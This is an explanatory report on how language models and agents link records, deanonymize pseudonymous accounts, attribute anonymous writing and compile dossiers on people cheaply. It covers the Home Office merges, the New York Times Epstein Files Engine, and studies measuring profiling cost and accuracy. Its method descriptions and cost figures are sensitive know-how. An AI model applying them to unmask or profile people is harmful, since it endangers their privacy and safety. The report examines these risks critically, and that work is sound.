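Suppose an archive covers 1 million people, and blocking leaves each with 100 candidate records that belong to somebody else. If the matcher wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 of these, it makes 1,000,000 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 false merges. A few people receive more than one, so about 9,950 people have a stranger's record in their file. The share of people affected is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*, where *f* is the false match rate and *c* is the number of other people's records each person is compared with.

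| False match rate per comparison | People with at least one stranger's record |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 95,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 634,000 |

If each person also has ten genuine records and the matcher finds them all, its precision is 99.9%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure for a system that misfiles something about 10,000 people, so an inspector should ask for the number of wrong links as well as the precision.

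The false match rate also depends on how alike the candidates are. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be realistic when most candidates share only a street or a surname. On the difficult pairs from OpenSanctions, GPT-4o's rate was about 1 in 26. If each of the million people had just one candidate as similar as the second Khalid Mehmood, that rate would add about 39,000 false merges.

A higher threshold reduces false merges but creates more split files, in which one person's records end up in two or more places. Pickard's letter about late rent is also signed "J. Pickard". If it has no address, it scores 45%, the same as the garage owner's letter, so a threshold of 40% puts both letters in her file and a threshold of 50% leaves both out. Only their content, such as the rent letter's mention of a husband who lost his job, can distinguish them. Split files also do harm. If Pickard's request to keep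 her new phone number secret is in a second file, a clerk who opens only the first may give the number to her husband.

Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, measured the trade-off between false links and missed ones in a simulation of Germany's 2031 census, which is due to replace questionnaires with linked government registers. They created 80 million artificial people, added realistic errors to their records, and linked the registers under 1,458 sets of conditions. As is usual in German official statistics, they tuned the matcher to avoid false links, and on average more than 99.9% of the links it made were correct. In one scenario with out-of-date entries and no identity numbers, it made 12,070 false links and missed 960,675 true ones, about eighty for every false link. With only names, birth date and sex to go on, which is more than many letters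 in an archive contain, it made 21,798 false links and missed 2.76 million true ones.

People would have to sort out the doubtful cases. Schnell and Weiand estimate that, for a single register, reviewing 450,000 of them at 15 minutes each would take more than 112,500 hours, or 66 people working for a year, and cost about €3.63 million.

Both errors affect some groups more than others. People with common names are more likely to receive somebody else's records, and Schnell and Weiand say twins are particularly hard to tell apart because they share so many details. They also note that some registers keep only the first of a person's forenames, so that "Thomas Peter" becomes "Thomas". Names transliterated from one alphabet to another are prone to both errors, as Dasanaike's results show. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, describe the problem in Indian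 identity checks, where naming conventions vary, spellings change between scripts and clerks make typing errors. An average error rate hides these differences, so an inspector needs a separate rate for each group. Reviewing fewer pairs can make those rates less reliable. When Lam and colleagues did so, their sample represented the sexes less well.

### A records system that merged strangers

The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, stores the identities that people submit with their applications on its Person Centric Data Platform. In a January letter, the Home Office (2023) explained that it had matched identities to reduce duplicate records, and that in rare cases a name might be attached to the wrong person.

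In March 2024 the immigration minister Tom Pursglove told Parliament that some "identity islands" contained the data of two or more people. He said this affected about 0.02% of records, or around 46,000, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2024), but denied that the platform had "misidentified" anybody. Asked in a second question how many people the merges had affected, he again gave the number of records, according to Parallel Parliament. Dyer, Taylor and Syal report in *More than 76,000 migrants affected by Home Office database fiasco* that leaked documents put the number of people at more than 76,000, and that the other data in their records often belonged to a complete stranger. Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* reports that some of those affected could not prove their right to work, rent a home or receive free medical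 treatment.

The Independent describes a case from December 2024 in which the Home Office's electronic visa system merged the details of a Canadian woman in Wales and a Russian woman in London. The Russian woman could see the Canadian's email address, phone number, nationality and passport details, and used them to contact her. The Russian woman then had trouble re-entering the UK at Heathrow after a Christmas visit to Russia. The Canadian's solicitor said the experience had left her "extremely traumatised".

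In November 2025, nineteen civil society groups wrote to the data protection regulator about errors in the visa system. The regulator had not committed to investigating when Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* appeared, although it had found a breach of data protection law in another person's case. The Home Office could check its matches against passports and photographs, which a council working from a pile of letters usually doesn't have.

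### Linking records that have no name

Some letters in an archive give no name, such as an anonymous tip that a tenant is subletting. Deanonymising such a letter takes much the same steps as entity resolution. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do it with online accounts. A model first summarises the identifying details in a person's posts, such as job, city and hobbies. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates. This step is the equivalent of blocking. A stronger model reads the shortlist and chooses one candidate or none, and the system reports the choice only if its confidence score is high enough.

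To test the system on cases with known answers, the researchers first took people who had linked to their LinkedIn profile from their account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and had the system restore the link. For the other tests, they split one person's Reddit history in two, either by film forum or by date with a year's gap between the halves, and had the system match them. They raised the confidence threshold until precision reached 90% and then measured recall. The older method in the table adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

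| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit before and after a gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

People who have written more are much easier to identify. In the film test, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In the test with a year's gap, every user had written at least 100 comments before the gap and 100 after it, but few people write to their council that often.

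Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles against Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 accounts, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by about nine percentage points, and by extending that line the researchers estimate 45% for a million accounts. Nobody has measured recall at that size. Recall at 99% precision is also less certain than the table suggests, because the table gives 45.1% for 89,000 accounts and the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0%.

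Lermen and colleagues also gave summaries of online profiles to an agent that could search the web, which cost $1 to $4 per person. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. On two small sets of Reddit users, it identified 52% and 25%.

The researchers then tried the agent on people who really were anonymous, using partly redacted transcripts that Anthropic had published of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. They ran it only on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names right after checking them by hand. In the other two cases, details in the transcript contradicted the person the agent had named. The success rate is reported both as 9 of 33 (27%) and as 9 of 125 (about 7%). The second figure is more useful to an organisation deciding whether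 to publish such transcripts, but it is a minimum because the agent never tried the other 92. Lermen, in a summary also titled *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, cautions that no ground truth exists for this test, so nobody can confirm the nine.

### Why the tests may overstate success

In the tests with known answers, Lermen and colleagues could include only people whose accounts they could link. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile on a forum may reveal more about themselves than someone who is trying to hide. The researchers accept that their measured recall may be too high for this reason, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among ordinary users.

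Even if that is right, precision would still fall in an archive, because every person in the tests above had a match to find and many anonymous letter-writers have none. The paper gives a formula for the effect:

precision = π*R* ÷ (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, *R* is recall, *W* is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong candidate, and *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it picks anyone. Suppose *R* is 50%, *W* is 2% and *F* is 5%. If everyone has a match (π = 1), precision is 96%. If only one person in ten has a match (π = 0.1), precision is 52%, so almost half of the names the system picks are wrong.

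Lermen and colleagues report that their method finds at least 9% of matches at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. By the formula, this requires the method to name a stranger for at most about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only about 5,000 such people, so the method must have made no such mistake among them. If its true error rate were 1 in 5,000, a test of that size would still show no mistakes more than a third of the time, but precision would be about 4% with matches that rare. The result therefore does not establish that the method works when only one person in 10,000 has a match.

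The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training, which would make the task easier. Lermen and colleagues think memorization cannot fully explain the results, because the system often did better when they gave the model more time to reason.

### Recognising the writer by style

An anonymous letter that contains no personal details can still resemble the author's other letters. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, ACL 2026) uses a language model to find such resemblances through a knockout contest. Software first narrows the pool of texts and randomly divides those that remain into groups. The model picks the text in each group most likely to share an author with the anonymous one, and the winners go on to the next round. Repeating the contest and combining the results makes the final ranking more reliable. On anonymous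 peer reviews, the method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy "well above chance". It also beat earlier methods on blog posts and on emails from the energy company Enron that became public during a federal investigation.

Of these sources, the Enron emails are the most like an office archive, and a much simpler method also works on them. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) took 500 emails from each of seven employees and trained an ordinary classifier to tell the senders apart. Its F1 was 82.5%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. The classifier relied mostly on short sequences of text, which could include sign-offs and project names as well as habits of style. Telling seven senders apart is also much easier than telling apart everyone in a company.

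In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model did only somewhat better than chance at identifying who wrote a scientific text. It narrowed five possible authors to about two, and the true author remained in 52% to 54% of cases. Picking two at random would keep the true author 40% of the time.

Style matching needs signed writing to compare with the anonymous text, and an organisation's archive holds more signed writing by its own staff than by anyone else. A council employee who has sent thousands of signed emails is therefore easier to identify as the author of an anonymous complaint than a resident who has written twice.

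## Asking an archive about a person: the Epstein files

Few organisations publish how they question an archive about named people. The New York Times did so for its Epstein Files Engine. Nguyen and colleagues, who worked on it, describe its design and use. The archive concerns Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. In late 2025 Congress ordered the U.S. Justice Department to release its files on him, with victims' names blacked out. The release of 30 January 2026 contained about three million pages, 200,000 images, 1.1 million emails and over a thousand recordings. Two weeks later, about 24 Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3% of it, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*.

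The Engine stores the archive's text and compiles a file on a person when a reporter asks for one, whereas the council's software keeps a page on each person. The Engine's approach is targeted profiling, but the target can be anyone the archive mentions.

### From a question to a cited report

A reporter could type a full question or only a name. Given a name, the Engine looked for unreported information about that person in the files. A language model turned the request into queries in SQL, a language for retrieving database rows that meet stated conditions. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues published, one query fetched every page of the release that contained the name or a variant of it, except pages that the system had flagged as copies. Another fetched the Times's own articles on the person, and a third fetched headlines about Epstein from other news organisations. The model then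 combined the results into a report with citations to the original documents and a section on existing coverage, all within minutes.

Many photographs were embedded in PDF pages, where a text query could not find them. One model cut them out, and a vision-language model wrote a caption and tags for each.

The example query matches letters, so it can't tell apart two people with the same name. It also misses pages where the OCR garbled the name or the writer called the person something else. Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, interviewed editors at five newsrooms about the release. A BBC editor told her that one significant story, about the former Prince Andrew apparently sharing confidential documents with Epstein, came from a listener. The listener had found the email behind the story while searching for initials, shortened names and places.

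### How this differs from ordinary retrieval

Most chatbots that answer questions about a set of documents use retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, perhaps the top twenty, and a language model writes an answer from them. Epstein Files, a free public site covering more than 2.2 million documents from the case, works this way.

This method works when one passage contains the answer, but it suits a profile less well because the model never sees the twenty-first passage. An SQL query returns every row that meets its conditions. It can also sort the rows by date or exclude some, and the model can write a new query for each question. If a clerk asked about Joan Pickard, ordinary retrieval might return the twenty letters that best fit the question. A query on her surname would return all seventy messages, including the garage owner's, but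 not the daughter's letter. A search by meaning might find that letter, and the Times had a separate tool for such searches.

Nguyen and colleagues contrast the Engine, whose reports are based on the records they cite, with chatbots that aim to give a final answer. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because the Engine's reports are also written by a language model, which can misread a record it cites correctly. The citation makes such a mistake quicker to find.

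### Recognising copies of the same page

The Justice Department released some material several times under new reference numbers. In a dossier on a person, one allegation on four copies of a page can look like four allegations. Reporters also waste time on old news because of the copies.

The Times's duplicate detector, called Diff, represents each page as a list of 449 numbers. Of these, 384 represent the meaning of the text and 64 are a fingerprint of the page's appearance, which records where neighbouring parts of the image differ in brightness. The last number is always 1, so that even a blank page can have a score. Diff gives text and appearance equal weight. For two pages that have both, the score is:

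similarity = (text similarity + image similarity + 1) ÷ 3

Each similarity on the right is 1 for a perfect match. Diff flags two pages as duplicates if they score 0.92 or more, so the text and image similarities must average at least 0.88. Suppose two tax forms from different years have a text similarity of 0.88 and, because their layout is the same, an image similarity of 0.97. They score 0.95, so Diff flags them even though they are different documents. Two copies of a letter with different words blacked out might have a text similarity of 0.95 and an image similarity of 0.81. They score exactly 0.92, so slightly heavier redaction would put them below the threshold.

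The Times set the threshold by hand during the investigation and measured its accuracy afterwards. One annotator judged 400 pairs, each a page and its closest match, sampled from 2.68 million pages. Only exact copies counted as duplicates.

| Threshold | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 82,417 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.92 (the one the Times used) | 630,316 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
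| 0.80 | about 2.68 million | 0.08 | 1.00 |

At the 0.92 threshold, about 176,000 of the flagged pages were true copies and about 454,000 were not. The newsroom accepted the false alarms because it wanted new information quickly, and the stricter threshold would have left about three-quarters of the copies in reporters' results. Nguyen and colleagues add that many of the false alarms were useful. Some were the same form filled in on different dates, which helps a reporter build a timeline. Others were the same page with different redactions, so one copy showed a name that the other hid.

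Reporters can benefit from such pages only if they see them, but the published example query drops every flagged page. If the Engine usually did the same, it may have left out documents because they resembled others. A reporter might then miss a story, or evidence that clears the subject of a file.

The figures are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.21 to 0.35 for precision and 0.69 to 1.00 for recall. The annotator could not judge pairs that made up 18% of the sampled population, such as those involving blank or fully redacted pages, and recall could be as low as 0.59 depending on how those pairs are counted. The test also covered only each page's closest match, so it does not show whether Diff found every copy.

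### What reporters asked for

A prototype answered its first question on 1 February, two days after the release. For about a week, the Times's AI team ran reporters' questions and pasted the reports into a shared document. Reporters got direct access on 9 February, and by mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions.

Reporters often asked for a profile of a named person. The Engine returned what the documents contained about the person, who appeared alongside them and what was new. In the first weeks, the prototype and the finished service produced more than 60 reports on named people or organisations. Reporters also asked for unreported payments, the network around a name, timelines of contact between two people, and coded language in Epstein's emails.

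In one case, the Engine searched for the author of an anonymous document by its style and found similar writing elsewhere in the release where the name was visible. Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether the match was right. The Times has also used AI to analyze writing style in its search for Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. According to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, AI helped examine hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts and pointed to a single suspect.

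At least 20 of the reports contributed to published articles, including stories about Goldman Sachs's top lawyer and Epstein's ties to Harvard. Many of the queries that led nowhere concerned living people and unproven allegations. Nguyen and colleagues write that the Times's verification standard "worked precisely because most leads did not survive it". They do not report how many leads were false rather than unprovable or not newsworthy, so the Engine's error rate is unknown.

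### The newsroom's checks

The Times told reporters not to trust the Engine's statistical claims, to treat its reports as fallible, and to verify every finding against the cited documents and add original reporting. The caution about statistics applies even though the Engine is built on a database, which counts reliably, because a count of the pages that mention someone depends on which spellings the query included and how many pages Diff removed. A reader of the finished report may not notice either.

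Original reporting matters because a cited document can itself be wrong. A reporter might, for example, use flight logs to confirm a meeting mentioned in an email. Kahn notes that even a single email can require substantial reporting before publication. George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, told her that AI could misinterpret context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, and that reporters should use it only as a starting point. Newsrooms also risk legal action if they wrongly link a named person to Epstein.

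### Public tools and the people in the files

Members of the public built tools on the same release without a newsroom's checks. Jmail, by the software engineers Riley Walz and Luke Igel, presents Epstein's emails in a Gmail-style inbox. Snelling reports in *Discover ‘Jwiki’* that Walz and Igel built the first version in one night, using Google's Gemini model to read the scans. Columbia Journalism Review puts the initial investment at about $10,000, and more than ten volunteers help run the project. Jmail has reported 25 million unique visitors since the January release.

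The same team then launched an encyclopedia, which press reports call Jwiki or Jikipedia, with AI-written entries on people in the files. The entry on Epstein's longtime assistant, for example, covers her background, her 224,747 emails with him and her visits to his properties. It ends with a "Criminal Exposure Assessment", which lists laws she may have broken. Readers could not correct entries at launch. Caffier, in *Jikipedia Makes Falling into an Epstein Rabbit Hole Easier Than Ever*, notes that the team promised a way to do so "soon", and on 18 February it began accepting proposed edits, which administrators review. The team published entries that the Times would have treated as leads.

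Another tool, EpsteIn, compares a user's LinkedIn contacts with the names in the files. If it matches on names alone, it will flag some contacts just because they share a name with someone Epstein knew.

Some volunteers do set rules for themselves. The investigative outlet Bellingcat hosts an online forum where members discuss the files. They must link every claim to its source, and they may not publish private details that would expose a person.

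The best-documented harm to victims came from the release itself. In March 2026 a survivor filed a class action against the Justice Department and Google, alleging that the files had identified about 100 survivors. Strangers now call, email and threaten them, according to the complaint, as quoted in CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026). The department said it had found unredacted victim details on 0.1% of the released pages, which is about 3,000 pages.

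The suit also alleges that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, generated content that let anyone contact the victims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. The survivors make a similar complaint about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department, Google and xAI have asked the court to throw out the claims, arguing that the disclosure was not wilful, Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports. Withdrawing the documents may not be enough, since the suit claims that unredacted copies remain on other websites.

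Other people suffered from being named without context. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, read out the names of six men on the floor of the House and accused the department of shielding "wealthy, powerful" people, but did not allege specific crimes. CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* reports the department's reply that some of them were "completely random people" whom the FBI had once picked for a lineup. Four of the six appear in only one document in the release, a list of twenty names. Khanna and a colleague found the names by reading the files themselves, without AI. A tool that searches by name would return the same list and cite it correctly.

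### The same tool on private citizens

Nguyen and colleagues designed the Engine so that a newsroom could replace the Epstein files with any other set of documents. If the council loaded its letters and call transcripts, the queries, Diff and the citations would work much as before, but most of the safeguards would be gone.

The Times began with about 30 names, which it chose based on years of reporting on Epstein, whereas a clerk could ask about any resident, with or without a reason. The Engine also selected findings partly by comparing them with what newspapers had already published. No newspaper has written about Pickard, so her chemotherapy and the police car outside her house would both count as new.

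An unproven lead at the Times stays inside the newsroom unless an editor decides to publish it. At the council, the clerk might act on the report directly, for example by refusing a repair or referring the family to social services. The report isn't published, so no outsider can spot the mistake, and Pickard may never learn why the council refused her.

Citations would let the clerk check each claim, but checking takes far longer than asking. If verifying an answer took an hour, the 4,500 questions that Times journalists asked would keep one person busy full-time for more than two years. The council also has no records comparable to flight logs that would show whether Colin at number 12 was right about the drinking. The clerk could phone Pickard and ask her, a better check than many reporters can make, but would have to tell her that the council had compiled the file.

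## What it costs to profile one person and a whole population

The Times reporters needed far longer to verify the Engine's answers than to get them. Similarly, when an organisation profiles a whole population, the computing cost is low, and a few numbers are enough to estimate it. Human checking costs far more per file, and the organisation can choose to skip it.

### The cost formula

A rough estimate needs three terms:

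cost = (people × tokens per person × price per token) + linking + human review

If a messaging service has 1 million users who have each sent 5,000 messages, or about 14 a day for a year, its archive holds 300 billion tokens at an average of 60 tokens per message. Reading all of it with a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens would cost $30,000, or 3 cents a person.

People who spent five seconds on each message would need about 6.9 million hours. That is roughly 3,500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year, and $139 million at $20 an hour. A determined state could have done this in a year with 3,500 readers, less than 4% of the Stasi's staff in 1989. Reading as much from each of the 16.4 million East Germans would have taken about 57,000 people. Many small companies could afford $30,000.

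The formula gives an even lower figure for the council. Its 600,000 letters and emails come to about 420 million tokens at 700 tokens each, and transcripts of its 30,000 hours of calls might add another 380 million. Having a model read everything would cost $80 at 10 cents per million tokens. Turning the recordings and paper into text would cost more. Transcribing the calls would cost $10,800 at the price OpenAI charged for Whisper in 2023, and recognising the text would cost at most about $600 on rented hardware, even if every letter and email were a one-page scan. The total is about $11,500. The clerk's 50,000 hours would have cost $1 million at $20 an hour.

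### Output, linking and a higher price

The $30,000 pays only for reading. The model also has to write records, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. If one message in ten contains something to record, and each record takes 250 tokens, the model writes 125 billion tokens.

Linking records adds less to the cost. If blocking leaves each person with 100 candidate records, as in the earlier example of false merges, there are 100 million pairs to judge. Ordinary matching software would do this at very little cost. Even if a language model judged every pair, at 500 tokens a pair, it would read only another 50 billion tokens.

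The table shows the cost of these steps at two sets of prices. The first is 10 cents per million input tokens and an assumed 50 cents per million output tokens. The second is the list price that *Profiling for Pennies* gives for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 62.6 cents per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

| Step | Tokens | At the low price | At Gemini 2.5 Pro's price |
|---|---|---|---|
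| Reading the messages | 300 billion in | $30,000 | $187,800 |
| Writing the records | 125 billion out | $62,500 | $625,000 |
| Judging possible matches | 50 billion in | $5,000 | $31,300 |
| Total | | $97,500 | $844,100 |
| Per person | | 10 cents | 84 cents |

Writing is the largest cost at both prices, so the total depends heavily on how much the model records. Jev, the model that coded the Texas crash reports, avoids most of this cost because it returns probabilities instead of text. At the $15 to $50 per million output tokens that the old-newspaper project assumed for a frontier model, writing the same records would cost $1.9 million to $6.3 million. An archive holder could cut that sharply by having a cheap model pick out the promising messages and sending only those to an expensive one.

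### Human review of flagged files

Nobody can read a million files, so an archive holder would have software flag some of them for a reviewer to check. Suppose the reviewer spends half an hour on each flagged file, comparing the main records with the messages that support them. At $20 an hour, that costs $10 a file. Reading all 5,000 of the profiled person's messages would take almost seven hours and cost $139.

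If the software flags 1% of people, review costs $100,000, slightly more than all the computing at the low price. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's price, review costs more than computing once the software flags more than about one person in twelve.

When the behavior sought is rare, most of the review money goes to checking false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the million users are doing what the archive holder is looking for. The software finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,990 people. Reviewers then have 10,890 files to check, and only 8% of them concern the right people. The review costs about $109,000, or $121 for each person correctly found.

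Lower model prices don't reduce the cost of human review, so review takes a growing share of the budget, and managers who want to save money will look to cut it first. An inspector can detect such cuts by dividing the reviewers' hours by the number of files they closed. If they closed 10,000 files in 500 hours, they spent three minutes on each, which is too little time to compare a file with its sources.

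### An agent against private investigators

Three studies have measured what it costs to profile one person. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an AI agent with professionals. The agent starts from a person's name and enough detail to rule out others with the same name, then writes a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online. These include social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks, according to Antipov (2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*).

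The researchers hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer the same 88 questions as the agent about seven volunteers' families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per volunteer. The agent matched that score for $16 per volunteer, the 18-fold gap the paper reports. At $70 per volunteer, the agent's score rose to 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had.

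The agent's first answers were the cheapest. There were about 12.6 questions per volunteer, so 55% is about seven correct answers, which cost roughly $2.30 each. About three more correct answers cost another $54, or almost $19 each. Someone profiling a population could stop early and get more than half the answers for less than a quarter of the price.

The 18-fold gap is probably too large as a measure of what an investigator is worth. The test took place entirely online, so the investigators could not interview neighbours, visit an address or consult records that exist only on paper. The sample of seven volunteers was also small. But the restriction to online work matters little for bulk profiling, because nobody would send investigators to visit a million people.

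### What the volunteers thought of their dossiers

Paleka and colleagues also produced full dossiers on about 140 people who had agreed to take part, and 89 of them read theirs and answered a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Participants rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

They also estimated how long a person would need to compile the same dossier. The median estimate was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times as much as the dossier. These estimates are weaker evidence than the test against investigators because most people have never compiled a dossier, and a long document about oneself probably looks as if it took a lot of work.

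About 80% of participants found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover. One dossier showed that two of the participant's relationships had overlapped, and another gave a home address that the participant was sure had never been online. About 27% thought the contents could do serious harm. A third of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and they may have thought differently.

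### Where the agent failed

Nearly 97% of participants found at least one mistake in their dossier. When the researchers checked 20 dossiers in detail, about 3% of the claims were false, and they could not determine whether another 2% were true. A family had made a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent identified the cat as a participant's sister. The agent also wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the participant said could end a career. Participants judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study.

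These rates are low for one dossier but would produce many errors across a population. If a dossier makes one claim every 40 words, 12,800 words contain 320 claims, of which about ten are false. If 13% of the false claims could do serious harm, each dossier would contain slightly more than one of them on average. A million such dossiers would contain more than a million seriously harmful false statements, spread so evenly that most people would have at least one. Reviewers would not find them by checking only the files that software had flagged.

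The researchers also tested whether a person could make the search more expensive. One volunteer planted false details online, such as a different birth year and hometown, slightly altered job dates, and a paper acknowledgement thanking an invented girlfriend. In its dossier, the agent reported that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost by 5%.

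At $100 each, dossiers on a million people would cost $100 million, about a thousand times the cost of processing the million users' messages at the low price. The web agent has to search for every fact and decide whether each page is about the right person. An archive holder already has the text in one place and often knows who sent it.

### Cheaper profiles from public sources

*Profiling for Pennies* tested a simpler agent, which starts from a person's name and main affiliation. To save money, it reads the short search-engine extract for each page and opens only the promising ones. The paper's abstract reports over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes at a cost under $3, but those numbers come from different runs. The cost figure comes from a run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the agent took 21 minutes per person and got 93% of its facts right. In a second test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it took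 six minutes per person and got 92% right.

The $3 figure is probably an upper limit. Gemini used about 565,000 tokens per person, which would cost $2.83 if all of them were charged at the output price. But an agent that reads web pages uses mostly input tokens, which are priced lower. If nine in ten were input, the cost would be about 60 cents.

In the first test, the agent profiled 30 computer science researchers and collected about 96 facts on each, of which about seven were wrong. Human experts spent 18 minutes on each researcher and collected about 15 facts, all correct. The experts might have found more with more time, so the comparison shows how fast each worked but is weak evidence of how much a person could find.

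The second test used 30 volunteers with varied jobs and backgrounds, who checked the results themselves. Only 70% of the web addresses the agent cited were correct, so a reviewer following the citations would often reach a page that did not support the fact. Half the people in the two tests were scholars, and the researchers acknowledge that scholars' publications and university pages make them easier to profile than most people.

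*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, reports the lowest price. Its system, AutoProfiler, profiles one pseudonymous account at a time, using four separate agents to plan, collect posts, extract facts and resolve contradictions. Each account took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 with GPT-4. The researchers estimate that a person would need an hour and cost 50 times as much.

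Much of the cost goes to coordinating the agents. The extracting agent alone cost $0.23 per account. In a test on 100 of the most-followed Twitter accounts, with names masked in the posts, GPT-4 could name the account's owner from that agent's findings 72% of the time. Using all four agents raised that to 92%. With Llama 3, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, accuracy rose from 60% to 86%, so someone who avoids commercial models can recover much of the lost accuracy by adding the other agents. The test is weak evidence about ordinary people, because GPT-4 already knew a great deal about these celebrities.

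AutoProfiler's token counts also show a weakness in the cost formula. The average account in the Twitter dataset had 123 posts of 21 words, or roughly 3,600 tokens, but the four agents took in 90,755 tokens per account. That is about 25 times the length of the posts, though the ratio may be too high because the cost figures cover celebrities, who may have posted more than the average user. The extra tokens were instructions, notes passed between agents and posts that they read again. If the messaging archive needed 25 times its own length in input tokens, reading it would cost $750,000 instead of $30,000. An inspector should therefore ask a supplier how many tokens it was billed for, not how large the archive is.

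| Study | Starting point | Cost per person | What people needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Name and identifying details | $16 to match investigators, about $100 for a dossier | Four hours, $284 | About 3% of claims false |
| *Profiling for Pennies* | Name and affiliation | Under $3 | 18 minutes for far fewer facts | 92–93% of facts right in the best runs |
| *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* | A pseudonymous account | $0.59 | About an hour | 86–90% of attributes right on Twitter, with GPT-4 |

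The prices differ mainly because the tasks do. A $100 dossier answers open questions using sources from anywhere online, while AutoProfiler reads a fixed set of posts. The agent Lermen and colleagues used to identify pseudonymous users falls between them, at $1 to $4 per person.

### From the public web to a private archive

All three studies used public sources, so their results apply to private archives only by extension. The costs they report are probably upper limits for an archive, which needs no web search. Their accuracy may not carry over, because an agent on the web can compare an employer's page, a public register and a relative's post, whereas the council may have only one letter about an event.

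The amount of text matters too. In the ACL study, Reddit users with fewer than 300 comments yielded 28 attributes on average, and those with more than 800 yielded 99. Pickard has written to her council far less often. But one of her letters may reveal more than hundreds of forum comments, because she wrote it to explain her circumstances to someone who needed to know them.

The closest test on private material is the smartphone study mentioned earlier. Its 465 participants installed an app that sent data such as their photos, calendars and contacts to a language model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026). The model drew conclusions about the participants and people they knew. A phone is easier to build a profile from than an office archive, though, because nearly everything on it relates to one known owner.

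### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average. It was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and dropped 750-fold, to 0.04 cents, in less than 18 months.

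If computing prices kept falling at the average rate for another year, the $844,100 of computing in the table would cost about $65,000, and a $100 dossier would cost about $8. Review would then cost more than computing if the software flagged at least one person in 150.

Epoch AI measures the price of a fixed quality of answer, but buyers often want better answers, so actual bills may fall more slowly. Paleka and colleagues' agent answered more questions when it spent more, so users may put the savings into longer investigations. Fees for commercial databases also don't fall with the price of models. Someone who only wants last year's quality on an archive they already hold would still get nearly the whole reduction.

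### Whether access to data is the real obstacle

One objection to all these figures is that cheap models change little, because the main obstacle for people who would misuse a dossier was always getting the data, not reading it. A stalker has no access to the council's letters, and an employer has no access to messages that staff send each other on an encrypted app.

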